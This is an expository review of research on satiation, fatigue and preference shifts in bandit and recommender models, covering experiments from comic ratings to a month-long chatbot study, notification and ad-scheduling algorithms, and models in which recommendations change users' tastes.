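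Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) found in *Variety Amnesia* that people who had tired of something recovered faster if they recalled the other things they had consumed. A bandit model would already have the other arms' past pulls in its history, so a reminder of them would change nothing. Treating items as independent is therefore at best an approximation, and it is a better one for items that people see as unrelated.

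### The comics experiment

Unlike the studies above, which weren't designed with bandits in mind, Liu and colleagues' 2023 comics experiment directly tested the bandit assumption of fixed rewards. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 comic strips and rated each from 1 to 9. The arms were five series: a liberal political cartoon, a conservative one, a family strip, an office strip and a gag strip.

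Two of the groups read the same 50 strips, ten from each series. One group, of 40 people, read the series in rotation, while the other, of 38, read all ten strips from one series before starting the next. Within each series, the strips came in the same order for everyone. If rewards were fixed, each series would have the same average rating in both groups, apart from chance. The same would be true of a rotting bandit, because each series was pulled ten times in both groups.

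The table shows how much higher the average rating was in rotation. Heavy readers are those who read comics daily.

| Series | All readers (95% interval) | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political | 0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | 1.48 | −0.66 |
| Conservative political | 0.45 (0.16 to 0.74) | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.55) | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.37) | 0.64 | −0.56 |
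| Office | 0.05 (−0.20 to 0.29) | 0.55 | −0.65 |

People liked the liberal cartoon 0.57 points more when other series came in between. They also liked the conservative cartoon and the family strip significantly more in rotation, but the gag and office strips showed no clear difference. Liu and colleagues used a 10% significance level, corrected for testing five series at once. The result for the family strip would not be significant at the more common 5% level.

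The order of the strips seems to have mattered, at least for the political cartoons, but how much is less certain. The intervals treat the ten ratings that each person gave a series as independent. Since some people rate everything highly, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The split between light and heavy readers is harder to interpret. Light readers may want variety while heavy readers like to settle into one series. But each combination of reader type and order has only 16 to 23 people, and a few generous raters in one group would raise its ratings for all five series, so a difference in the same direction for all five isn't five separate confirmations. Among heavy readers, the gap in ratings between the two orders also stayed about the same throughout the session. An effect of repetition should grow as the repetitions add up, as it did for light readers, so the steady gap could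 be a difference between the people who saw each order.

Another possible explanation is that readers became bored with comics in general, since few people normally read 50 strips in a row. In the block order, they would have been tired for all ten strips of whichever series came last, while in rotation they would have read some strips from every series while fresh and some while tired. The experiment can't separate this general boredom from satiation with a particular series.

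The session took less than 30 minutes, so it can't show whether readers would have recovered by the next day or whether their taste in comics had changed. It also can't trace a recovery curve, because a series came back either immediately or after four other strips, which gives at most two points.

### A month of conversations with a language model

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants were asked to talk with a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to its internal activations to push its replies towards a chosen trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated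 emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.

Each person was randomly given one of five versions of the model, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, with the unmodified model in the middle. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated UK policy. After each conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

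In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. Satiation accounts for only about half of that drop, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. The trial therefore had both a declining arm and an improving one. If people had only tired of the relationship-seeking versions, the lead would have shrunk to about 8 points.

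People rated the warm and cold versions nearly equally helpful, and these ratings hardly changed over the month, even though people came to like the warm model less. The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging, and people liked the most intense version less.

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the model.

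### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure that an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually move together, but they can come apart, as when someone keeps reaching for her phone while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues used the engagingness and likeability ratings to measure liking, and separation distress to measure wanting. They then sorted participants by how the two changed over the month:

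| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45% | 23% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 14% | 18% |

They see signs of dependency in the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional topics.

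Sadness at the end of a week's conversations is an indirect measure of wanting, and it could also reflect ordinary fondness. Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study. Although 44% did, the warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The self-reported evidence is therefore stronger than the behavioural evidence. People who had talked to the warm versions also reported a greater intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. In a separate study, a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

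A bandit with one reward per arm can't represent both a fall in how engaging people find something and a rise in how much they want to come back to it. In a rebounding bandit, for example, repetition can only lower the reward. Suppose the arm is a warm conversation. If a service fits the model to engagingness ratings, it will find that people tire of these conversations and will space them out. If it fits a curve to how much the same people want to come back, the curve may go up, and the best plan would then be to offer as many conversations as possible.

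Separate curves for liking and wanting would describe her better, but the planner would still have to choose which one to maximise. That choice may go unnoticed because common engagement signals mix the two. For example, she may return because she enjoyed the last conversation or because she missed it.

### Recovery over weeks and months

There is least evidence on how people recover over longer periods. Redden describes two studies with opposite results. In one, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation. In the other, people heard the chorus of a favourite song 20 times, and their enjoyment had hardly recovered three weeks later. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* reports that people who recalled the other songs they had heard during those three weeks regained significantly more of their enjoyment.

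The three-week result is hard to fit into a rebounding bandit, where satiation shrinks by a constant factor each round. If a one-minute break undoes most of the fall, as it seemed to in the nine-play experiment, an hour should undo practically all of it, and nobody should still be sick of the song after three weeks. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't rule out the model, but it suggests that people recover through more than one process.

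Memory may affect satiation. According to Redden, people with amnesia satiate less, and people satiate more when an altered clock makes them think that less time has passed since they last had something. If so, satiation depends partly on how long people believe the delay was.

The chatbot trial can't settle this, because everyone had the same weekday schedule. Measuring recovery would require randomly assigning breaks of different lengths, such as a day for some people and a month for others. Other chatbot trials aren't much longer. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list five, including this one, that lasted three to twelve weeks. They point out that participants in such trials talk to the model on a fixed schedule and know that researchers are reading their conversations, so they may behave differently from ordinary users.

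A music or video service may keep the same customer for years, but none of these experiments shows whether a retention factor estimated in one week would still hold six months later, or whether a listener who stops playing a genre for a season returns with the same taste for it.

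## Recommenders that plan for boredom and fatigue

Companies that run recommenders rarely have controlled experiments on boredom, so designers usually estimate it from logs of what people did. When reward depends on history, a new policy soon produces histories that are missing from the log, so the log can't show how people would have reacted to them. Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, give this as their reason for fitting a model to logged data and testing policies on simulated users who follow the model. Much of the evidence on boredom-aware recommenders comes from simulations like these, which show what a policy would gain if the model were right. A live test, in which a company tries a new policy on some of its real users, is stronger evidence. The clearest live results come from notifications.

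### Predicting when a listener wants a song back

Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015), in *Just in Time Recommendations*, inferred boredom from the gaps between a person's plays of the same item. In their model, a listener is in one of two hidden states for each item. In the sensitisation state she is highly engaged with it, and in the boredom state she has no interest in it. The model is semi-Markov, meaning that her chance of changing state depends on how long she has been in the current one. In an ordinary Markov model, a listener who has been bored for a month is just as likely to recover tomorrow as one who became bored yesterday.

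The model can predict when a listener will return to a song, so a service could recommend the song around that time. On logged data, the model predicted return times better than earlier models. But the listeners in the log returned on their own, so the test doesn't show how they would have reacted to a recommendation.

### Film genres and recent exposure

Warlop and colleagues summarise recent exposure in a single number, the recency $\rho$. A genre gets 1 point if the system recommended it in the last round, 1/2 for the round before, 1/3 for the one before that, and so on back to a fixed limit. Five dramas in a row give a recency of 2.28. The expected rating is a polynomial in this number, with separate coefficients for each genre:

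$$r = \theta_0 + \theta_1\rho + \theta_2\rho^2 + \dots + \theta_d\rho^d$$

The system can calculate the recency from its own past choices, whereas the satiation level in a rebounding bandit is hidden. It therefore only has to estimate the coefficients. The drawback is that the model uses the same assumed rate of forgetting for every genre.

"Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning" fits its model to 100,000 ratings from MovieLens. The model predicts a film's rating from recency, a measure of how often and how recently the viewer has watched that genre. Ratings for action, comedy and thrillers fell as recency rose. Drama ratings rose at first and then fell, a pattern that most satiation models exclude. In the paper's simulation, a viewer rates a drama 2.75 if she has seen none recently, 3.61 if her last film was a drama and 3.41 if her last five were.

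Polynomials of degree 5 explained 81% to 91% of the variation in the average rating at each level of recency, but averages are much easier to predict than individual ratings. The dates in MovieLens record when people rated a film, not when they watched it. Someone who rates 30 old favourites in one evening looks like someone who watched 30 films in a row, and if she starts with the best ones, her ratings will fall even if she isn't bored.

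The recommender plans by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which choices lead to the most reward over time. The state is the list of recent genres. With ten genres and a memory of five rounds, there are 100,000 possible lists, few enough for a computer to find the best repeating cycle, but with 20 genres and a memory of ten there would be about 10 trillion. The learning algorithm, LinUCRL, adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated rating, as UCB does, and plans with these higher estimates. Its regret against the best policy overall is of order $\sqrt{T}$. That is a stronger benchmark than most satiation papers use.

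Warlop and colleagues ran LinUCRL for 2,000 rounds in two simulators. One used the film ratings, and the other used 15 days of data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown the same people two versions of its recommendations, A and B, in varying proportions.

| Policy | Average film rating | Ad clicks compared with always showing A |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | – | +46% |
| Greedy policy, given the true rewards | 3.536 | +61% |
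| LinUCRL, learning as it goes | 3.540 | +67% |
| Best plan, given the true rewards | 3.555 | +95% |

For films, the best plan beat the greedy policy by only 0.02 points. Both did much better than a learner that sought only the best immediate rating and averaged 3.43. Planning ahead adds little because a policy that accounts for the viewer's boredom already switches genres at roughly the right times.

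The gap for advertisements is much larger, but it probably overstates what a real system would gain. The simulator uses a separate click rate for each of 1,024 recent histories. Some of those rates will be too high by chance, and a planner seeking the highest rates will tend to favor those. People with different histories may also have differed in other ways.

### Notifications

The language-learning app Duolingo sends its users daily reminders to practise. The arms are message templates, and the reward is whether the user completes a lesson within two hours. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) subtracts a penalty from a template's score if the user has seen it recently. The penalty halves after a fixed number of days.

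Suppose template X has a score of 0.05, template Y has 0.03, and the penalty for sending a template starts at 0.04 and halves every 15 days. The day after the app sends X, its score is about 0.01, which is lower than Y's if Y has no penalty. After 15 days, X's score is back up to 0.03, the same as Y's. The app picks templates at random but favours those with high scores, so it keeps gathering data on the others. The rule doesn't plan ahead. As in a recharging bandit, it depends on the time since the user last saw a template, not on how many times she has seen it.

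Some templates also suit only certain users. *Summary of system*, an online explainer, gives the examples of people about to lose a streak of daily practice and people preparing for a trip. Bandit researchers call an arm that is sometimes unavailable a "sleeping arm". Comparing the average rewards of such templates would be misleading, because users with long streaks are likely to practise whatever the message. Yancey and Settles therefore compare each template with the others the app could have sent in the same situations.

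In a live test, the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a strong existing method. These small percentages add up to a large gain for an app with millions of users. The test measured the effect of the whole algorithm, not of the penalty for recent use alone.

Duolingo's rule chooses which message to send, while Twitter's system decided when to send one. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Is now a good time?* that too many notifications may lead people to turn them off. Their reinforcement-learning method weighs sending a notification now against its later effects, and it improved user retention in a live experiment on Twitter.

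For Instagram's daily digest notifications, Meta (2022) used machine learning and causal inference, which estimates what would happen without a notification, to find very active users who would probably see the content anyway. Meta reported that it sent fewer notifications and improved the overall user experience. This approach needs no model of fatigue, because a notification that changes nothing isn't worth sending if it has even a small downside.

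### Health messages that wear off

Reminders to be active can lose their effect if they come too often and regain it after a pause. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, call this model a ROGUE bandit, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each type of message has a state $x$ that changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B\pi_t + K,$$

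where $\pi_t$ is 1 if the system sent that message in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The state stays within fixed limits. The expected reward depends on the state and on a constant $\theta$, the message's underlying effect.

With $A = 0.5$, $B = -0.5$ and $K = 0.5$, the state of an unused message settles at 1. Sending the message three times in a row lowers the state to 0.125, and two rounds of rest bring it back to 0.78. The equation is close to that of a rebounding bandit, where every arm starts fresh and the learner has to estimate how fast people tire. In ROGUE, the learner is instead given the equation for the state and has to estimate $\theta$ and how tired of the message each person already was at the start.

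Mintz and colleagues tested their UCB method on simulated people based on data from a physical-activity programme. It increased daily steps by roughly 1,000 compared with other algorithms.

*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) addresses a conflict between helping trial participants and learning from them. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly randomise whether each participant gets a message, and afterwards test whether the messages worked. A bandit that personalises the messages soon stops sending those that seem ineffective, which leaves too little data to measure their effect.

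The ROGUE-TS algorithm uses Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws a plausible state and effect for each message from its current beliefs, then sends the message that would be best under those values. Its regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{3/4}$. However, this bound uses a weak benchmark, which compares each choice with the best one available given the messages the learner has already sent. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the benefit of holding back a good message to keep it effective.

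To protect the later statistical test, Li and colleagues set a minimum probability for each option, including the option of sending nothing. When $A$ is between 0 and 1 and $\theta$ adds directly to the reward, the minimum is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1+A}{1-A} + \frac{2\sigma^2 z^2}{N\Delta^2}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of participants, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Delta$ is the smallest effect the trial should detect. The number $z$ depends on the error rates researchers accept. It is about 3.24 for a trial of two messages against no message, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting real effects.

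Suppose 15 people each receive 90 decisions, with $A = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$. Each option must then have at least a 9.6% chance of being chosen in every round, or about nine uses per person. With 30 people, the minimum falls to 6.4%. Adding participants shrinks only the second term, because each new person's starting state is also unknown.

The minimum probability makes the algorithm depart from its preferred choice in at most about 17 of the 90 decisions. This limit would be the same in a longer trial, because the minimum falls as the number of decisions rises. The maximum loss per participant would therefore also stay the same, and it would be a smaller share of a longer trial.

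Li and colleagues evaluated the method with data from a trial among office workers, who could receive a message every 30 minutes asking them to stand up or to move. The reward was the reduction in sitting time over the next half hour. They estimated the model from this trial, then ran the algorithms on simulated workers for 1,000 decisions, or about 12 working weeks. ROGUE-TS gained nearly one more minute of standing per half hour than the next best algorithm, although the researchers also describe the earlier UCB method's reward as close to that of ROGUE-TS. In a further simulation, the versions with a minimum probability reached the required statistical power, unlike those without one. The versions with a minimum also lost less reward than choosing at random throughout, the usual way to guarantee enough data.

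Each arm has its own state, as in a rebounding bandit, so if a worker is tired of interruptions in general, the algorithm may switch between the two messages when it should send neither.

### Where to place advertisements

Advertisements have a similar scheduling problem, except that the only choices are how many to show and when. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, give the $i$-th showing the reward

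$$R_i = B(i) - \gamma\sum_{j<i}\delta^{\,t_i - t_j}.$$

The first part, $B(i)$, depends only on how many times the person has seen the advertisement. It includes the benefit of growing familiarity and the fading of that benefit, so each further showing changes it by less. The second part is a penalty for annoyance, scaled by the constant $\gamma$. Every earlier showing adds to the penalty, and its contribution shrinks by a factor of $\delta$ for each unit of time since then.

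As with identical songs in a rebounding bandit, the best schedule for a fixed number of showings is the one with the smallest total penalty over all pairs. Here, though, every showing is of the same item, so the schedule can only change the gaps. These are the best times for four very short advertisements in an hour of video:

| $\delta$ per minute | Time for the penalty to halve | Best times (minutes) |
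|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 minutes | 0, 20, 40, 60 |
| 0.98 | 34 minutes | 0, 10, 50, 60 |
| 0.99 | 69 minutes | 0, 0, 60, 60 |

When the penalty fades quickly, only neighbouring advertisements combine to annoy the viewer, so the best schedule spaces the advertisements evenly to keep neighbours as far apart as possible.

When the penalty lasts much longer than the video, it falls almost in a straight line as the gap grows, so the best schedule maximizes the sum of the gaps between all pairs of advertisements. With four advertisements, lengthening the interval between the second and third widens four of these gaps, because each of the first two advertisements moves away from each of the last two. Lengthening either of the other intervals widens only three. All the available time should therefore go in the middle, with two advertisements at each end.

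Between these extremes, a few advertisements are placed at the ends and the rest are evenly spaced between them. Darmasubramanian and colleagues prove that there is only one best schedule and give a fast algorithm that finds it almost exactly. The algorithm chooses the number of advertisements by calculating the best schedule for each possible number and comparing the totals.

The gains from better timing are modest. At $\delta = 0.98$, the best schedule has a total penalty of 3.11, compared with 3.19 for both even spacing and two at each end. Darmasubramanian and colleagues also find small differences in their simulations, but expect them to matter for revenue at scale. They didn't test the schedules on viewers. Two experiments they cite, one on video and one on podcasts, found that people disliked advertisements at the beginning less than those in the middle. This fits half of the prediction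 but doesn't cover advertisements at the end.

Applying the model also requires a value for $\delta$ in the right units. Earlier studies put it between 0.7 and 0.99, but a viewer with a value of 0.98 per minute is very different from one with 0.98 per day. The guarantee for advertisements that take up time holds only if the best schedule leaves enough time for the first advertisement to finish before the second starts, so it doesn't apply to the clusters.

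The model also leaves out the programme that the advertisements accompany. Viewers who stop watching during the opening advertisements never see the ones at the end, and the breaks that made television more enjoyable in the experiments of Nelson and colleagues came in the middle. A streaming service that cared about viewers' enjoyment would need to add a term for it.

### Breaks and limits on novelty

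A person can tire of a whole service as well as of one item. In *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020) attribute this fatigue to too much irrelevant content and too many similar recommendations. In their model, similar items make each other less attractive, and users are more likely to leave when they dislike what they see. The platform therefore has a reason to vary its recommendations even when the most relevant items are all similar.

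In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) let the system pause its recommendations. They model the user's interest as a limited resource, using the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. Interest corresponds to the prey, which grows back by itself, and consumption corresponds to the predator, which depends on the prey. If consumption uses up interest faster than interest recovers, both collapse.

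A simpler calculation from fisheries shows how breaks can increase total use. Suppose a user's interest is a number $q$ between 0 and 1 that grows back at a rate of $q(1-q)$, and consumption uses it up at a rate of $hq$, where $h$ is how hard the service pushes. Suggesting breaks lowers $h$. The two rates balance when $q = 1 - h$, so long-run consumption is $h(1-h)$, which is 0.09 at $h = 0.9$ and 0.25 at $h = 0.5$.

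Saig and Rosenfeld's algorithm learns a policy for suggesting breaks that maximises long-term engagement. They tested it on partly synthetic data, in which simulated users behave according to their model. They say further work must establish how well the model describes real people. Their argument also assumes that long-term engagement is closely tied to well-being, which the simulation can't test.

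In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) look for the point where a service should stop adding variety. They use "exploration" to mean the amount of unfamiliar or varied content a person receives, not a learner's exploration of its arms. A user is saturated when more of this content no longer increases her engagement.

Ayiku and colleagues ran four standard recommendation methods on logs from MovieLens and the music service Last.fm, and compared the variety of each recommended list with how often it contained the item that the person chose next. On Last.fm, one method became steadily less accurate as variety increased, while another improved and then levelled off. On MovieLens, the curves were flatter. People with short histories reached saturation earlier, and the researchers conclude that a service shouldn't push novelty equally hard on everyone.

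The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The people in the logs never saw these lists, so a miss is a bad prediction rather than evidence that the person was tired of novelty. A method also has less data to predict from when someone's history is short. The study puts a user's saturation point at the first step where engagement fails to rise, but if variety had no effect, random noise would produce such a step immediately for about half the users. A live test that randomly varied the amount of unfamiliar content would avoid these problems.

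### Fatigue as a cost to the operator

In all these systems, fatigue matters because it lowers a number that the operator has chosen to maximise:

| System | What it maximises | How fatigue lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, Warlop and colleagues | Ratings | Recent films in a genre lower the next rating |
| Duolingo reminders | Lessons completed within two hours | A template works less well soon after its last use |
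| Twitter notifications, O'Brien and colleagues | User retention | People turn notifications off |
| Workplace prompts, Li and colleagues | Reduction in sitting time | Repeated prompts lose their effect |
| Advertisement spacing, Darmasubramanian and colleagues | The advertiser's reward | Recent showings annoy the viewer |
| Breaks, Saig and Rosenfeld | Long-term engagement | Overuse wears out interest |

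Duolingo's algorithm counts a reminder as a full success if the learner finishes a lesson, even if the reminder annoyed her. Her annoyance counts against the reminder only once she starts ignoring the messages. A system like this will therefore reduce the pressure on people who respond by leaving, but it gains nothing by doing the same for people who are just as tired and stay.

The workplace prompts come closest to serving the person's own aim, since a participant in a trial to reduce sitting presumably wants to sit less. The prompts match that aim because of the choice of reward, not the habituation model.

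## Models in which recommendations change what people want

Satiation fades with rest, but a preference shift changes what the person wants, and rest may not undo it. If a listener is tired of folk music, a service should wait and then play folk again, but waiting may not help if she no longer likes folk.

### One fall in ratings, two explanations

Suppose a music service plays folk music for a listener every evening for three months, and her rating of a typical folk song falls from 8 out of 10 to 5. She may be satiated, or the exposure may have taught her that she prefers other music. The service's log would be the same in both cases.

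The obvious test is to stop playing folk and see whether her rating returns to 8. The break has to be long compared with the time satiation takes to fade, which the service doesn't know. If satiation fades by 1% a day, 74% of it remains after a month, and her rating has recovered only to 5.8. After a year, her rating would be back to 7.9. A service that checked after a month could easily mistake slowly fading satiation for a lasting change.

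As in any test of recovery, the service would have to assign breaks from folk at random. Some listeners should keep hearing folk, in case ratings are falling for another reason. The service should avoid promoting other genres during the break, since that might also change listeners' tastes.

Her ratings of other music can also help distinguish satiation from a change in taste. Satiation with folk should lower her enjoyment of folk and perhaps of similar music. If her taste has moved from folk to jazz, she should also rate jazz tracks she has never heard higher than she would have before. If exposure makes her like folk more, satiation can't be the explanation.

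### Taste as a list of numbers

Curmei and colleagues model shifts like these starting from a standard representation in recommender systems. A person's taste at time $t$ is a list $\pi_t$ with one number for each item feature, and each item is a list $v$ of the same length. The person's rating of an item is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching numbers) plus noise. With two features, jazz and pop, a listener with taste $(0.2, 0.8)$ rates a pure jazz track, $(1, 0)$, at 0.2 and a pure pop track, $(0, 1)$, at 0.8, before noise.

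Curmei and colleagues then turn three effects from psychology into rules for how taste changes after each recommendation $v_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Mere exposure:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t = \gamma\,(v_t-\pi_t)\\
\text{Operant conditioning:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t = \gamma\,|s_t|\,\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t-\pi_t\bigr)\\
\text{Hedonic adaptation:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t = \gamma\,(\bar\pi-\pi_t)
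\end{aligned}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the effect, $s_t$ is how much better or worse the item was than expected, and $\bar\pi$ is a fixed baseline taste.

**Mere exposure.** Taste moves a fixed share of the way towards whatever the service recommends, whether or not the person liked it. Suppose the service plays the pure jazz track to the listener above, with $\gamma = 0.1$. The difference $v - \pi$ is $(0.8, -0.8)$, and adding a tenth of it to her taste gives $(0.28, 0.72)$. Her rating of the jazz track rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and her rating of the pop track falls from 0.8 to 0.72. After ten jazz tracks the ratings are 0.72 and 0.28, almost the reverse of where she began.

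Her liking for pop falls because of the formula, as the mere-exposure experiments don't imply that people come to like other things less. The formula can even lower the rating of the item shown. A listener with taste $(1.5, 0)$ rates the jazz track at 1.5, but hearing it moves her taste towards $(1, 0)$ and lowers the rating to 1.45.

In **operant conditioning**, animals and people repeat behaviour that brings a reward, as when a rat in B. F. Skinner's experiments learned to press a button for food. Curmei and colleagues apply this to content by moving taste towards an item that turns out better than expected, and towards the item's opposite, $-v$, if it turns out worse. The expected rating is an average of past ratings that gives recent ones more weight.

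The formula they print for surprise has the sign the wrong way round:

$$s_t = \arctan\bigl(\text{expected rating} - \text{actual rating}\bigr).$$

By this formula, a song that beats expectations has negative surprise, so the listener would like it less afterwards. The paper's verbal description requires the actual rating minus the expected one, and the examples here use that version. The paper's proof that tastes stay bounded relies on its claim that the arctangent keeps surprise between −1 and 1, but surprise can reach about 1.57. For this rule on its own, tastes still stay bounded if $\gamma$ is below about 0.64, and the paper's simulations use 0.1.

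Disappointments have more effect than pleasant surprises. Suppose the listener with taste $(0.2, 0.8)$ hears the pop track, and it beats her expectations by 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.1$, her rating of it rises by about 0.01. If it falls short by 0.5, her rating drops by about 0.08. The drop is larger because her taste is already close to the track and far from its opposite. Curmei and colleagues note that real users may not show this asymmetry.

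**Hedonic adaptation.** In psychological research, people's happiness returns to its usual level after good or bad events. In the model, taste drifts back to the baseline $\bar\pi$ whatever the service recommends. This drift is hard to tell from recovery from satiation, so a rating that recovers after a break doesn't prove that the listener was only tired of the music.

### What a greedy recommender does to each kind of person

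Curmei and colleagues simulated these rules with several recommenders, including a greedy one that relies on predicted ratings.

Under mere exposure, the greedy recommender soon repeats one item, and the person's taste converges to it. The system's predictions therefore become accurate partly because the person has changed to fit them. In the simulation, the system starts with a random estimate of the person's taste. If it wrongly predicts that a pop fan likes jazz and keeps playing jazz for long enough, the pop fan becomes a jazz fan.

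Under operant conditioning, the user's taste oscillates. Her expected rating starts at zero, so a good first item pleasantly surprises her. Her taste moves towards it, her rating rises, and the greedy recommender picks it again. Eventually her expectations catch up with her ratings. Any small disappointment then pushes her taste towards the item's opposite, which lowers the next rating and disappoints her again. This repeats until her taste is near zero and she has no strong feelings about anything. Her expectations gradually fall until an item pleasantly surprises her, and the cycle restarts.

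In a log, these oscillations would look much like satiation followed by recovery, although the model does not include satiation. Curmei and colleagues found no reports of such oscillations in the psychological research they reviewed, and they see this as a reason to test the rule on real users.

Under hedonic adaptation alone, taste returns to the baseline whatever the recommender does. When hedonic adaptation is combined with either of the other rules, taste still moves but stays closer to the baseline.

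Curmei and colleagues offer these rules as precise hypotheses that a platform could test, without claiming that any of them fits real recommendation data. For example, ratings should stay fairly constant under mere exposure even as the recommended content changes, but rise and fall under operant conditioning.

### A recommender with momentum

Platforms often judge a recommender by engagement (the average rating) and diversity. Curmei and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, which is highest when a person's consumption is spread evenly over the items. Engagement and diversity usually conflict, because varied recommendations include some that fit the person less well.

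When tastes are fixed, the softmax rule has the highest entropy of any rule with the same average rating. It recommends each item with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{predicted rating}}$. A high $\beta$ makes the rule nearly greedy, and a low one makes it close to uniformly random.

Curmei and colleagues add a filter to this rule and call the result a recommender with momentum. It considers only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the person's taste has just moved. In a simulation with 1,000 items, two features and mere exposure, it got higher ratings and more diversity than softmax, but it did worse when tastes were fixed.

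The recommender changes a listener's taste. Someone who starts with jazz gets soul, then pop, then rock, and eventually jazz again. She rates each track highly because the previous tracks have pulled her taste towards it. Over a year she hears a bit of everything, so the entropy is also high, but in any one week she may hear little variety.

A platform that compared the two rules on these metrics would choose the one that changes tastes more. Curmei and colleagues consider this undesirable and point out that real algorithms may do the same thing less visibly, whereas here the filter is explicit in the formula.

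### Does amplification have a limit?

Under mere exposure, taste can't move beyond the items on offer. Other models don't limit the feedback loop in this way. The clearest case is in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). In its model, a person's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and she clicks on the item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. In the paper's simulation, $\mu$ rises by a small amount $\delta$ each time she clicks on the item and falls by $\delta$ each time she ignores it.

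At $\mu = 0$ she clicks half the time, so her interest is equally likely to rise or fall. At $\mu = 1$ she clicks 73% of the time, so it rises by $0.46\delta$ on average, and at $\mu = 3$ by $0.9\delta$. The further her interest is from 0, the faster it moves away from 0 on average. If the system shows the item often enough, her interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1.

This requires $\delta$ to be positive. Jiang and colleagues draw $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and state that interest diverges for every item. For items with a negative $\delta$, a click lowers interest, so interest keeps returning towards zero. Those items behave like songs that wear out and recover, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

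When exposure amplifies a user's interest in an item, random recommendations only slow the amplification. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items at a steady rate so that the system can limit how often it shows each one.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, argue that this model leaves out how real recommenders choose items and learn from one item about similar ones. In their own model, the system gives each item a score $s$ and predicts that the person will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. They assume that her true probability of liking the item is always somewhat more extreme than the prediction:

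$$\text{true probability} = \sigma(s) + \text{drift}(s),$$

where the drift is positive for items with positive scores and negative for those with negative scores.

With medium sensitivity, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted probability of 62% and a true probability of 79%. The system learns from her reactions and raises the score. At a score of 1, the prediction is 73% and the true probability is 85%, so the system raises the score again. At a score of 2, the gap is only about half a percentage point, so the score grows slowly, but the prediction always stays below the true probability. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's estimate of her taste grows in every round, provided that the items vary in every feature. In their simulations, her probability of liking each item moves towards either 1 or 0.

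Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, build in a limit by giving every taste and every item a length of 1. Taste can then turn but not grow. A person's taste turns towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, by an amount that depends on the strength of her reaction:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t + \eta\,(\pi_t^\top v_t)\,v_t.$$

Suppose her taste is at an angle of 60° to a song, giving a rating of 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. Each time the service plays the song, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1.1. After ten plays the angle is 34° and the rating 0.83, and after twenty the angle is 14° and the rating 0.97. If she had started at 120°, with a rating of −0.5, repeating the song would have driven her taste toward the direction exactly opposite the song, whereas under mere exposure she would have come to like it.

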